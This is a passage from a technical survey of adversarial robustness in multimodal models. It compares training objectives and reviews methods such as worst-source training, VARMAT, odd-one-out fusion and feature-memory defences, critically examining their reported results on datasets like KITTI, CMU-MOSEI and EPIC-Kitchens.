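Suppose a batch holds two clips with these losses:

| Attack | Clip A | Clip B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio alone | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
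| Video alone | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Under the average objective, the program trains on all four cases. If it picks the worst modality overall, it compares 1.7 with 1.1 and trains only on the audio attack, although clip B is vulnerable to the video attack. Under the per-example objective, it trains on the audio attack for clip A and the video attack for clip B.

Averaging lets a low loss on one modality offset a high loss on another. Losses of 3.0 and 0.2 average 1.6, while losses of 1.7 and 1.6 average 1.65, so the first model scores better under the average objective even though its worst loss is nearly twice as large. The per-example objective avoids this, but it depends on the quality of the attacks. If the search for audio perturbations is poor, the measured audio loss will be too low and training will seldom use the audio attack.

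With a separate budget for each input, $\ell_{\text{joint}}$ is at least as large as every $\ell_m$, so a very low joint loss would protect against every single-modality attack. Real models don't reach a joint loss that low, and joint training never pairs an attacked input with a clean one, so it doesn't train them to rely on the clean input when the two disagree.

The single-modality objectives need $M$ attacks per batch instead of one. Adversarial training for several kinds of noise has the same problem. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) describes stochastic adversarial training, a form of averaging that reduces the computation by drawing one kind of attack at random at each step.

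### Robustness to noise everywhere and robustness to noise in one source

Kim and Ghosh chose the worst modality overall. Their linear example shows why training on noise in all sources is a poor substitute. Suppose the model gives weights $c_1$ and $c_2$ to the two sources' private information. It also takes the shared component from both sources, with weights $g_1$ and $g_2$ that must add up to $c_3$. Random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in source $i$ then causes an expected squared error of $\sigma^2(c_i^2 + g_i^2)$.

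Noise in both sources causes the sum of the two errors, which is smallest when $g_1 = g_2$, whatever the private weights $c_1$ and $c_2$ are. The worst-source loss also takes the private weights into account. With $c_1 = 1$, $c_2 = 2$, $c_3 = 4$ and $\sigma = 1$, the two solutions are:

| Training goal | $g_1$ and $g_2$ | Error, noise in source 1 | Error, noise in source 2 | Error, noise in both |
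|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in both sources | 2 and 2 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 13.0 |
| Worst single source | 2.375 and 1.625 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.3 |

The second solution moves weight away from source 2, which already has the larger private part. This lowers the worst single-source error by 17% but raises the error by 2% when both sources are noisy. If one source's private part is large enough, no split can make the two errors equal, and the best model takes the shared component entirely from the other source.

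Kim and Ghosh also analyse an adversarial version, in which a linear classifier faces an $\ell_\infty$ attack of size $\epsilon$. An attack on source $i$ lowers the score of the true class by $\epsilon(|c_i| + |g_i|)$. They conclude that when the private weights differ by no more than the shared weight, ordinary joint adversarial training can defend against single-source attacks equally well.

The joint objective permits the balanced solution but does not favor it. In the same example, a joint attack lowers the score by $7\epsilon$ for every split in which $g_1$ and $g_2$ are both between 0 and 4. The worst single-source attack lowers it by $3.5\epsilon$ if the weights are 2.5 and 1.5, but by $6\epsilon$ if they are 0 and 4. The joint objective has the same value in both cases, so some other factor, such as which modality training happens to learn first, determines how well the model resists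 a single-source attack.

### Training a car detector on its worst source

Kim and Ghosh turn the worst-source loss into two training algorithms. Both use clean data on every other step to protect ordinary accuracy. On the remaining steps, TRAINSSN adds noise to one source at a time, computes the batch loss for each source, and updates the network on the version with the highest loss. For two sources, this takes three forward passes and one backward pass. TRAINSSNALT alternates between the sources without comparing losses. A third algorithm, TRAINASN, adds noise to all sources together and is the standard method.

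The test case was AVOD, a detector that locates cars in three dimensions from a camera image and a laser scan. The dataset was KITTI, which consists of recordings from a car driving on public roads. Kim and Ghosh added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 191 to pixel values that range from 0 to 255, and of 0.15 to the coordinates of the laser points. They report average precision, a score that falls when the detector misses cars or marks cars that aren't there. These are the results at the moderate difficulty level, with a network that averages the features of the two sources:

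| Training | Clean | Noise in one source (lower score) | Gap between the two sources | Noise in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 72.7 | 41.8 | 22.4 | 26.4 |
| Noise in both sources (TRAINASN) | 66.7 | 52.7 | 12.7 | 47.7 |
| Worst source (TRAINSSN) | 67.1 | 62.1 | 3.4 | 55.4 |
| Alternating sources (TRAINSSNALT) | 67.6 | 57.6 | 8.7 | 56.2 |

Worst-source training raised the weaker score by 20 points. The stronger score (the weaker one plus the gap) also rose slightly, from about 64 to about 66. So the training improved the weaker case without harming the stronger one, at least against random noise. It also did better than TRAINASN when both sources were noisy. Kim and Ghosh suspect this is partly because averaging the features works poorly when all the data are corrupted.

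The clean score fell by 5.6 points at the moderate difficulty level but by less than half a point at the easy and hard levels. The ranking of TRAINSSN and TRAINASN also depends on the fusion layer. With a layer that learns a sparse mixture of feature channels from the two sources, the detector scored 54.0 under single-source noise without any robust training. At the moderate level, it scored 60.4 with TRAINSSN and 58.3 with TRAINASN, but at the easy level TRAINASN scored higher, 74.2 to 68.2. TRAINSSN was ahead again, 57.9 to 53.5, when Kim and Ghosh deleted three quarters of the laser beams or of the image rows instead of adding noise.

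These corruptions are all random, and Kim and Ghosh leave adversarial attacks on deep fusion models to later work. An algorithm that evens out the damage from noise may not do the same for PGD attacks.

### Average and maximum training against several kinds of noise

Researchers have compared the average and per-example objectives most carefully in models with one input, where the attacker chooses between kinds of noise instead of modalities. Tramèr and Boneh trained on attacks of every kind or, for each example, only on the attack that caused the highest loss. A model trained against several kinds of noise usually made 5% to 10% more errors on each kind than a model trained against that kind alone.

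Tramèr and Boneh also prove that some of this loss of robustness is unavoidable in a simple task. One strong feature usually equals the label, and many weak features each lean slightly towards it. Tiny changes to every feature ($\ell_\infty$ noise) overturn all the weak features but leave the strong one intact. A large change to a single feature ($\ell_1$ noise) flips the strong feature but hardly affects the sum of the weak ones. A classifier can rely on the strong feature or the weak ones, but its average error over the two attacks is always at least 50%. They call such pairs *mutually exclusive perturbations*.

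Attacks on two modalities can be mutually exclusive in the same sense. Suppose an attacker can replace one input completely. The attacker could then produce a clip that combines the sound of tap dancing with video of someone chopping wood, either by changing the audio of a wood-chopping clip or by changing the video of a tap-dancing clip. Whichever class the model assigns to the mixture, at least one of those two attacks succeeds. The same holds for any two classes, so the model can withstand the attacks only on clips of a single class. With 27 equally common classes, its any-modality accuracy cannot exceed 3.7%, whatever the training objective. Smaller attack budgets help only to the extent that they stop the attacker from making one class's sound or picture resemble another's.

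When robustness is possible, per-example maximum training should be the natural way to reach it, since it targets exactly the any-attack measure. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, found that it often falls short. The results table in *robust union* (2020), their code repository, gives the accuracy of three networks on the first 1,000 test images of CIFAR10:

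| Test | Maximum training | Average training | Multi steepest descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 81.0% | 84.6% | 81.7% |
| $\ell_\infty$ attack | 44.9% | 42.5% | 47.6% |
| $\ell_2$ attack | 61.7% | 65.0% | 64.3% |
| $\ell_1$ attack | 39.4% | 54.0% | 53.4% |
| Worst attack for each image | 34.9% | 40.6% | 46.1% |

Maximum training did worst on the measure it is meant to optimize. Its weakness is the $\ell_1$ attack, where it is almost 15 points behind average training. Maini and colleagues explain that both simple methods run a separate PGD search for each kind of noise, and that each search ignores the perturbations the other kinds allow. Maximum training then picks the strongest of several incomplete attacks. If PGD searches one kind of noise badly, that kind would rarely be picked, so the network would train on little of it. Tramèr and Boneh found that standard PGD is inefficient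 for $\ell_1$ noise, which fits this account but doesn't prove it.

*Multi steepest descent* (MSD), from Maini and colleagues, combines the searches. At each step it tries one move of each kind, projects each result back into the set allowed for that kind, and continues from the result with the highest loss. The paper reports 47.0% accuracy against the worst attack for each image, slightly above the repository's figure.

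Multi steepest descent (MSD) probably would not transfer well to modalities. Sets of small $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ changes to one image overlap heavily, so the search can move between them and keep most of its progress. Audio-only and video-only changes overlap only at the clean clip. MSD would switch from audio to video only if a single step on the clean video gave a higher loss than another step added to the existing audio change. It would therefore mostly stay with whichever modality gave the higher loss after the first step. Running each single-modality attack to the end and then comparing the losses is safer, provided that both searches are good.

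### A curriculum for joint attacks

The joint objective also takes a lot of computation on video, since the attack has to compute a perturbation for every frame and every stretch of sound. Zhang, Liang and colleagues reduce this computation in their audio-visual training method by cutting each clip into segments, sampling some of the frames in each segment, and computing one perturbation that all frames in the segment share.

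The attack maximises the classification loss together with two other terms. One steers the perturbation towards features that stay constant over time, and the other pushes apart the audio and video features of the same clip. A curriculum varies the difficulty in cycles. At the start of a cycle, the attack uses few frames and few steps, and training switches off a small share of the neurons in the fusion layer. All three quantities rise during the cycle.

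Zhang, Liang and colleagues tested eight audio-visual models on Kinetics-Sounds against their own strongest attack. Their method was on average 2.28 points more robust than the runner-up, CRMT combined with adversarial training. On MIT-MUSIC, a set of 685 videos of musical performances, the lead was 2.2 points. In this independent comparison, CRMT came ahead of plain adversarial training and three other defences. In a test of schedules on one model, masking a constant 20% of frames and neurons gained 3.8 points over plain adversarial training, and varying the masked share along a cosine curve added 1.4 more.

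The comparison favours the new method, because it trains on the type of attack used in the test, while the adversarial-training baseline trained on ordinary ten-step PGD. The 2-point lead could shrink or vanish under PGD. The method also does nothing to divide effort between modalities, since sound and picture each get a fixed budget. The defences are tested only against joint attacks, so the results do not show which input remains weaker.

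### How VARMAT measures vulnerability

VARMAT, an adversarial training method by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, directly addresses how to divide effort between modalities. It builds on *fast adversarial training*, which saves time by using single-step attacks. Such training is prone to *catastrophic overfitting*, in which the model learns to resist the single-step attack but abruptly loses its resistance to stronger ones.

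The method perturbs encoded features instead of raw inputs. Let $x_m$ be the features of modality $m$, $g_m$ the gradient of the loss with respect to them, and $\|\cdot\|$ the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The attacker may change modality $m$ by at most $w_m\lambda\|x_m\|$, where $\lambda$ is the attack strength and the weights $w_m$ add up to 1. For a small perturbation, the loss rises by approximately the sum of the products $\delta_m \cdot g_m$. Each product is largest when $\delta_m$ points along the gradient and uses the whole budget:

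$$\delta_m = w_m\lambda\|x_m\|\,\frac{g_m}{\|g_m\|}, \qquad \Delta L \approx \lambda\sum_m w_m\,\|g_m\|\,\|x_m\|$$

The vulnerability of a modality is therefore $v_m = \|g_m\|\,\|x_m\|$, the gradient norm times the feature norm. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass. Like the vulnerability indicator, it doesn't change when the features are rescaled.

An attacker who knows the values $v_m$ can spend the budget where it does most harm. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues divide each $v_m$ by the total and pass the results through a softmax with a temperature $T$, which controls how strongly the budget concentrates. With vulnerabilities of 6, 3 and 1, the options compare as follows:

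| Division of the budget | Weights | Rise in loss, divided by $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3.3 |
| Softmax, $T = 0.5$ | 0.52, 0.29, 0.19 | 4.2 |
| All on the most vulnerable | 1, 0, 0 | 6.0 |

V-FGSM and V-PGD are the softmax versions of the standard attacks, tested at $T = 0.5$. At that temperature, no modality out of three can receive more than 79% of the budget, even if the other two have no vulnerability. V-PGD is therefore stronger than an attack that splits the budget evenly, but it is not the worst-case allocation.

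### The training penalty

Instead of training on this attack, VARMAT keeps the even budget and adds a penalty on the gradients:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L(f(x+\delta), y) + \beta\sum_m \|g_m\|$$

Here $g_m$ is the gradient on clean features and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, set to 1,000 for one dataset and 50 for the other two. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues leave out the feature norm, arguing that a network could lower the full product by shrinking its features towards zero, which would damage what the features can express.

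The more vulnerable modalities receive the stronger correction only in a limited sense. Reducing the largest gradient norm by one unit lowers the penalty by the same amount as reducing the smallest by one unit, so the penalty reduces total sensitivity without favoring equal sensitivity across modalities. A vulnerable modality receives more correction because it has more sensitivity to reduce. A penalty on squared norms would put more weight on reducing the largest.

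Leaving out the feature norm also creates an opposite loophole. If an encoder multiplies its features by 10 and later layers compensate, the gradient norm and the penalty both fall to a tenth without changing the model's decisions. This cannot explain the measured gains, because the attacks in the tests also grow with the features, but it could make the penalty less effective.

### VARMAT's gains on three datasets

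Zhang, Zhao and colleagues added the penalty to four fast training methods. FGSM-RS starts each attack from a random point, while FGSM-EP, FGSM-MEP and FGSM-PCO reuse information from earlier epochs. They used the HighMMT network throughout, on three datasets: CMU-MOSEI (sentiment), UR-FUNNY (humour) and AVMNIST (images of digits paired with sound). They trained with $\lambda = 0.01$ and tested with $\lambda$ up to 0.5, which allows a perturbation half as long as the features. An example counts as robust only if the model classifies both the clean and the attacked version correctly. The table shows accuracy in percent under PGD at $\lambda = 0.5$.

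| Base method | CMU-MOSEI: without | With VARMAT | UR-FUNNY: without | With VARMAT | AVMNIST: without | With VARMAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 55.76 | 68.49 | 40.45 | 56.43 | 1.78 | 3.08 |
| FGSM-EP | 63.77 | 68.58 | 49.43 | 57.18 | 0.35 | 11.08 |
| FGSM-MEP | 63.79 | 67.46 | 46.50 | 54.25 | 1.22 | 4.50 |
| FGSM-PCO | 61.73 | 65.58 | 41.21 | 59.55 | 1.17 | 5.70 |

The penalty helps in all twelve comparisons, but the typical gain is smaller than the abstract suggests. The AAAI 2026 version by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues reports improvements of 12.73%, 22.21% and 11.19% on the three datasets, which are the largest differences across all base methods and attacks. The average gains in the table are about 6, 12 and 5 points. At $\lambda = 0.2$ on CMU-MOSEI, the gains under PGD are between 1.1 and 3.6 points.

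AVMNIST is the weakest case. The best model reaches 11.08%, about what a model would score by always guessing the same digit out of ten. That gain also came with a drop in clean accuracy, from 67.72% to 62.16% with FGSM-EP. On the other two datasets, clean accuracy rose or fell by less than 2 points.

Models that always give the same answer are a concern on the sentiment and humour tasks too, because no attack can change their predictions. Robust accuracy of 54% to 60% on UR-FUNNY is hard to interpret without the share of the most common answer, which the paper's tables do not include. Clean accuracy there is 62% to 66%, so the penalised models have not collapsed to a constant answer, but they have only a narrow range in which to show any skill.

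The PGD attack was also weak, because it took ten steps of one tenth of the budget each, and a perturbation reaches its full allowed size only if every step points the same way. Larger steps and several random starts might lower all the figures in the table, though not necessarily by equal amounts.

### Whether the penalty evens out the modalities

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues plot the results of single-modality attacks on CMU-MOSEI and report that VARMAT significantly improves accuracy when the attack hits a highly vulnerable modality and maintains accuracy when it hits one of the others.

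Their tables allow a second check. If a model were equally vulnerable through every modality, shifting the budget would gain an attacker nothing, and V-PGD would do no more harm than PGD. The extra accuracy that V-PGD removes is therefore a rough sign of remaining imbalance:

| Base method | CMU-MOSEI: without | With VARMAT | UR-FUNNY: without | With VARMAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 0.6 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
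| FGSM-EP | 4.9 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| FGSM-MEP | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| FGSM-PCO | 8.1 | 7.4 | 5.4 | 1.5 |

The extra loss shrinks in five of the eight cases and grows in three. It grows most for FGSM-RS on CMU-MOSEI, the source of the headline gain on that dataset. VARMAT is still more accurate than its baseline under V-PGD in every row. So the penalty reliably lowers overall sensitivity but only sometimes evens it out across modalities, as expected from a sum of gradient norms. The check is crude because the models also differ in overall accuracy and V-PGD is not the strongest way to shift an attack budget.

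### Why training on the stronger attack failed

In the ablation on CMU-MOSEI, training on V-FGSM produced a worse defence than training on an attack spread evenly across modalities, the opposite of what we would expect if V-FGSM is the better attack. All figures are accuracy in percent under PGD at $\lambda = 0.5$, which attacks all modalities together.

| Training strategy | FGSM-RS | FGSM-EP | FGSM-MEP | FGSM-PCO |
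|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even budget, no penalty | 55.76 | 63.77 | 63.79 | 61.73 |
| Budget shifted to vulnerable modalities | 35.54 | 17.51 | 52.14 | 26.60 |
| Attack on video only | 51.88 | 59.96 | 62.76 | 64.98 |
| Penalty on the most vulnerable modality only | 62.63 | 66.79 | 65.15 | 63.45 |
| Penalty on all modalities (VARMAT) | 68.49 | 68.58 | 67.46 | 65.58 |

Training on the shifted budget scored lower than the even baseline with all four base methods, by up to 46 points. Training with attacks on only the video, the undefended model's most vulnerable modality, scored lower than the baseline with three methods and higher with one.

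Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to instability. Recent fast methods start from perturbations or other information saved in earlier epochs. If each modality's budget changes from epoch to epoch, the saved information no longer fits the new attack. This is a reasonable account for FGSM-EP and FGSM-PCO, but it can't explain all the results. FGSM-RS saves nothing between epochs, yet it still lost 20 points under the shifted budget. FGSM-MEP reuses earlier information but lost the least, 12 points.

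Another possible explanation is that training hardened the video but neglected text and audio, so the test attacks succeeded through those two inputs instead. The video-only results fit this explanation in a mild form, since three of the four models lost between 1 and 4 points. The shifted-budget results fit it poorly. That strategy re-estimates vulnerability during training, so its budget should follow the weak point as it moves. If training used the same temperature as the tests, every modality would also keep at least 11% of the budget. The video-only strategy gives text and audio no budget, yet it was 11 to 42 points more accurate than the shifted budget. Neglecting the other inputs therefore reduces accuracy, but the loss is much smaller than the collapse.

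One version of the rival account remains possible. The budget might keep shifting to whichever modality is weakest, so that the defence of one lapses while the attack concentrates on another. In that case, the weak point would move and training would also be unstable. Recording accuracy under each single-modality attack after every epoch would reveal such swings, but the ablation reports only final accuracy under an attack on all modalities.

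Catastrophic overfitting is another possible explanation. Concentrating the budget on one modality makes its single step larger, and fast training tends to fail when single steps are large. A model that had overfitted in this way would do well under FGSM and badly under PGD, so results for both would show whether this happened, but the table includes only PGD.

The penalty results suggest spreading the effort across modalities. Penalising only the currently most vulnerable modality beat the baseline in all four cases, by 1 to 7 points, but penalising all modalities did better still. For a defender, the vulnerability estimate seems more useful for measuring what to reduce than for choosing which modality to attack in training.

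### The penalty that looked best

Another variant in the ablation, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues call the trap, penalised the full product $\|g_m\|\,\|x_m\|$, the quantity that the derivation identifies as vulnerability. This variant had the highest accuracy of all under the feature-space attack, almost as high as on clean data, so the researchers tested it again with perturbations of the inputs.

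| Penalty and test | FGSM-RS | FGSM-EP | FGSM-MEP | FGSM-PCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full product, features attacked ($\lambda = 0.5$) | 75.83 | 74.52 | 74.31 | 72.80 |
| Gradient norm only, features attacked ($\lambda = 0.5$) | 68.49 | 68.58 | 67.46 | 65.58 |
| Full product, inputs attacked ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 7.15 | 29.51 | 13.74 | 2.76 |
| Gradient norm only, inputs attacked ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 9.58 | 50.03 | 39.33 | 53.67 |

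With the full product, accuracy fell below 30% for every base method, even though the relative budget was a fifth as large. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the attack's constraint. The feature-space attacker's budget is a fixed fraction of the feature norm, so a network with smaller features faces a smaller perturbation. For example, the attacker may move features of length 10 by 5, but features of length 1 by only 0.5.

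Shrinking the features would not by itself make a model robust, because later layers that amplify the small features also amplify the perturbation, so some other change must have contributed. For instance, the penalty may have produced a loss surface whose gradients mislead PGD, as happened with the digit classifier that Tramèr and Boneh trained on several kinds of noise. The paper reports neither the feature norms of the trained models nor results from a gradient-free attack, either of which would help identify the cause.

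### What an attack on features leaves untested

Working in feature space puts the budgets on a common scale. It also covers data such as hospital tables, which have no agreed definition of a small change, and avoids running the encoders again at every attack step. But an actual attacker changes the sound or the picture, and can affect the features only through the encoder.

By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to an input is the gradient with respect to the features multiplied by the encoder's slope. VARMAT penalizes only the feature gradient. If training halved that gradient while the encoder became three times as steep, the feature-space test would show an improvement, but a small change to the input would do 50% more damage. Nothing in the training loss prevents this. The ranking of modalities by vulnerability could also differ between features and raw inputs, because a modality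 with vulnerable features may have a stable encoder. The finding that video is the most vulnerable input on CMU-MOSEI therefore holds for features but may not hold for the recordings themselves.

VARMAT with FGSM-RS, the source of the 12.73-point gain, scored 68.49% under the larger attack on its features but 9.58% under the smaller attack on its inputs. The other three VARMAT models scored between 39% and 54% under the input attack. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues note that these perturbations may exceed the natural range of a modality, so a realistic attacker might do less harm.

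That test compares VARMAT only with the full-product penalty. It includes no model trained by ordinary fast adversarial training, so it gives no evidence that VARMAT makes a model harder to attack through its actual inputs. The small experiment still missing would run the same input-space attack on the four baselines, then attack each input separately.

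## Can the fusion step ignore the attacked modality?

Balancing methods and adversarial training use every input to make a prediction and are meant to limit the damage from an attack on one of them. A model could instead detect the corrupted input and predict from the others. This works only if the model identifies the right input and the others carry enough information to replace it.

### A fusion layer that can leave out one input

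Yang, Lin and colleagues start from an ordinary fusion model with $k$ modalities, trained on clean data, and freeze its encoders. They then add two parts. The *odd-one-out network* $o$ is a small classifier that receives the features $z_1,\dots,z_k$ of all modalities and returns $k+1$ probabilities. Entry $i$ is the probability that modality $i$ is inconsistent with the others, and the last entry is the probability that every input is clean. The new fusion layer contains $k+1$ small networks. Network $e_i$ combines the features of every modality except $i$, written $z_{-i}$, and $e_{k+1}$ combines them all. The layer's output is their weighted average:

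$$z_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} o(z)_i\,e_i(z_{-i}) + o(z)_{k+1}\,e_{k+1}(z)$$

Each training update then has four steps:

1. Compute the features of a clean example and train the odd-one-out network to classify it as clean.
2. For each modality in turn, attack that input with PGD while the others stay clean. The attack targets the complete model, including the new parts.
3. Train the odd-one-out network to name the attacked modality, and train the fusion layers to predict the correct class anyway.
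4. Add up the losses from the clean and attacked versions and update only the odd-one-out network and the fusion layers.

This method applies adversarial training to the fusion step alone. It changes only 3.3% of the parameters in the object detector described below, but about 65% in the action-recognition model, which has large fusion layers.

The layer averages instead of choosing, so correctly detecting the corrupted input doesn't remove it completely. Suppose the odd-one-out network assigns a probability of 0.9 to the audio being corrupted, and the layers after the average are linear. If the audio-free network gives the true class a lead of 2, and the networks that still receive audio put it 20 behind, the final lead is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2, so the model errs even though it identified the attacked input.

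### Results with three modalities

The experiments cover three tasks. EPIC-Kitchens has 39,596 clips filmed from the cook's viewpoint, and the model names the action in each as a verb and a noun, using video frames, optical flow and audio. In KITTI, the model finds cars, pedestrians and cyclists from a colour image, a depth map from a laser scanner and a depth map computed from two cameras. In CMU-MOSI, the model judges whether a speaker's opinion of a film is positive or negative from text, video and audio. The attacks use ten-step PGD on every input except text, where they replace one word per sentence.

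The table shows the percentage of actions with both verb and noun correct, the average precision (%) for cars at medium difficulty, and the percentage accuracy on the two sentiment classes. The gated model scales each modality's features by a learned weight and was adversarially trained on single-modality attacks. The last column shows a two-input model trained without the attacked modality.

| Task and attacked input | Ordinary fusion | Gated fusion, robust training | Odd-one-out fusion | Two other inputs only |
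|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens, none | 30.2 | 30.6 | 31.4 | |
| Video frames | 0.0 | 6.2 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| Optical flow | 0.0 | 14.3 | 22.1 | 23.8 |
| Audio | 0.0 | 7.0 | 22.1 | 25.6 |
| KITTI cars, none | 93.5 | 89.4 | 90.6 | |
| Colour image | 14.3 | 57.2 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Laser depth | 1.6 | 46.5 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Stereo depth | 3.6 | 41.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 |
| CMU-MOSI, none | 79.8 | 78.8 | 82.0 | |
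| Audio | 56.9 | 69.3 | 73.2 | 78.6 |
| Video | 51.2 | 64.2 | 69.9 | 73.4 |
| Text | 39.5 | 59.4 | 66.1 | 69.8 |

Two clean inputs gave the ordinary models almost no protection. On EPIC-Kitchens and KITTI, Yang, Lin and colleagues found that a three-input model under attack was not significantly better than a one-input model under the same attack. Averaging the outputs of three separately trained networks also left accuracy at 0.0% on EPIC-Kitchens, because nothing limits the size of a single network's scores. Perturbations computed against a one-input classifier cut the three-input model's accuracy from 30.2% to 0.4% or less, so the attacker didn't need to know the other inputs.

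Odd-one-out fusion improved on the gated model under all nine attacks, with little change in clean performance. The drop on cars is within the variation between validation splits. The attacker in these tests knew the whole defence, including the odd-one-out network. Under this adaptive attack on the video frames, the gated model scored 6.2% and the odd-one-out model 16.8%. When the perturbations came from single-input classifiers instead, the scores were 22.7% and 24.5%, so the large difference appeared only under the adaptive attack.

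The robustness gains come from different parts of the method on different tasks. Yang, Lin and colleagues tested the model with a random odd-one-out network in place of the trained detector. On EPIC-Kitchens, accuracy under attack fell back to 0.0%, so detection was essential. On CMU-MOSI, the model with the random network still scored 63.0% under the text attack, 23.5 points above ordinary fusion, and the trained detector added only 3.1 points more. Most of the gain on CMU-MOSI therefore seems to come from adversarial training of the fusion layers.

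End-to-end adversarial training, which also updates the encoders, appears slightly more robust than odd-one-out fusion on CMU-MOSI (69.9% under the text attack) but scores only 61.2% on clean data. An attacker can always leave the input unchanged, so accuracy under the strongest attack cannot exceed clean accuracy. The model's true robust accuracy is therefore at most 61.2%, and the comparison favours odd-one-out fusion more than the published figures suggest.

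### What remains after exclusion

Once a model excludes an input, its accuracy can't exceed what the others support. The accuracy of the two-input models is an estimate of this ceiling. A model that extracts something useful from a weakly attacked input can exceed it, as the odd-one-out model did with 24.5% under the transferred attack.

On EPIC-Kitchens, the effect of detection can be separated from that of the ceiling. The odd-one-out network identified the attacked input in 73.4% of cases for video frames, 88.6% for optical flow and 84.7% for audio, where guessing would give 25%. If every missed attack caused an error, and detection were unrelated to whether the other inputs were enough for a correct prediction, accuracy would be the detection rate times the ceiling. That gives 16.1%, 21.1% and 21.7%, close to the measured 16.8%, 22.1% and 22.1%. The defended model loses 14.6 points when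 its video frames are attacked. Perfect detection would recover about 5 of them, and the other 9.5 are lost because sound and motion do not supply the missing information.

Detection of the attacked input was much better on KITTI, at 93.5% or more for each attack. The EPIC-Kitchens detector also misjudged a third of the clean clips. On KITTI, each input is nearly sufficient alone. One-input models reached 87.0% to 92.9% on cars, against 93.5% for the model using all three. Yang, Lin and colleagues attribute the better detection to this redundancy, which makes a corrupted input easier to spot and to replace. Inputs that complement each other raise clean accuracy more but give the defence less overlapping information to use.

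The ceiling also determines where the defended model is weakest. For cars, the ordinary model's lowest score was 1.6, with the laser depth under attack. The defended model's lowest score was 85.1, with the colour image under attack, which is the input that the other two replace least well.

Modality imbalance limits how much accuracy a model can keep by ignoring the attacked modality, because a neglected encoder provides little useful information when the preferred input is gone. Freezing the encoders preserves this weakness. Yang, Lin and colleagues avoided much of it on KITTI and CMU-MOSI by first training each encoder on its own modality. In the Kinetics-Sounds models of Yang, Wei and colleagues, a perfect detector that removed the attacked audio would leave 23.0% accuracy after joint training and 59.1% after CRMT. Rebalancing strengthens the neglected encoder, while exclusion removes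 the attacked input, so a balanced model should gain more from a good detector.

To exclude an attacked input, the fusion step also needs features from the other inputs that the attack has not changed. In a test on UCF101, three frames of a clip served as separate inputs and the attacker changed one. A late-fusion model kept 62.0% accuracy, but a model that joined the frames before its encoder kept only 20.8%, although their clean accuracies were similar. When streams mix early, the corrupted input alters the features that the fusion layer would otherwise rely on.

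### Separated features and a memory of clean ones

Tian and Xu try to repair corrupted features instead of excluding them. Their defence has two parts, and it works with two modalities. The first adds a loss that penalises the cosine similarity of a clip's audio features $f_a$ and video features $f_v$:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \frac{f_a \cdot f_v}{\max(\|f_a\|\,\|f_v\|,\ \eta)}$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss and $\eta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Although sound and picture of the same event usually correspond, Tian and Xu argue that pulling their features together during training would discard what each modality contributes separately. Pushing the features apart, while the classification loss keeps classes distinct, should produce compact clusters within each modality, so an attacker would need a larger change to move an input out of its cluster.

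The loss doesn't guarantee this. In a model that concatenates the two feature vectors, reordering the video features and their classifier weights in the same way can change the cosine similarity but never the prediction. Compact clusters may or may not form, depending on how training reduces the loss.

The second part is an *external feature memory*, a matrix $M$ for each modality whose columns are features of clean training clips. For a possibly corrupted feature vector $f$, the model finds a sparse combination of columns that approximates it:

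$$\min_\alpha\ \|f - M\alpha\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\alpha\|_1$$

The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps most entries of $\alpha$ near zero. The reconstruction $M\alpha$ should discard changes that don't resemble the training data. But the model averages this reconstruction with the original vector, so even a perfect reconstruction leaves half of the attacker's change in place. A perturbation that makes the audio resemble another class's training features would also survive the reconstruction.

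The table shows accuracy in percent on Kinetics-Sounds under the *momentum iterative method*, a multi-step gradient attack in which each step's direction builds on those of earlier steps. The *prototype conformity loss*, a defence from image recognition, pulls the features of each class together.

| Model | Clean | Audio attacked | Video attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 72.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 | 0.3 |
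| Video only | 66.1 | 66.1 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Prototype conformity loss | 64.5 | 63.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |
| Dissimilarity loss and memory | 71.3 | 44.7 | 16.0 | 10.0 |

The full defence raises worst-case accuracy under a single-modality attack from 9.6% to 16.0%, but it helps mostly against the audio attack. The gap in accuracy between the two attacks grows from 1.6 to 28.7 points. The prototype conformity loss achieves a better worst case by almost ignoring the audio, and its clean accuracy is below that of the video-only model. Tian and Xu designed their combined score to penalise such modality bias, but on this dataset it is 19.4 for the prototype conformity loss and 15.5 for their own method. Their method leads on the other two datasets they tested.

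Tian and Xu conclude that fusing audio and video does not always improve robustness. On MIT-MUSIC, their fused model kept 15.4% accuracy under FGSM attacks on both inputs, compared with 11.5% for an attacked video-only model and 0% for an attacked audio-only one, but on Kinetics-Sounds the video-only model did better than the fused one.

Ordinary gating didn't improve robustness either. Tian and Xu tried a gate in which the audio features set a multiplier for each video feature and vice versa. With the audio under attack on MIT-MUSIC, this gated version of concatenation scored 45.2%, against 51.9% for plain concatenation. The test set has only 104 clips, so the difference is about seven clips, but the direction makes sense because the gate lets the corrupted audio rescale the clean video features.

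### Two inputs that disagree

With two modalities, a mismatch shows that something is wrong but not which modality to drop, since an attack on either could have caused it. With more modalities, the clean ones can outvote the corrupted ones. If each modality could identify the class alone and an attacker could replace any $t$ of them, a majority vote would need at least $2t+1$ modalities, so three or four modalities would tolerate only one replacement.

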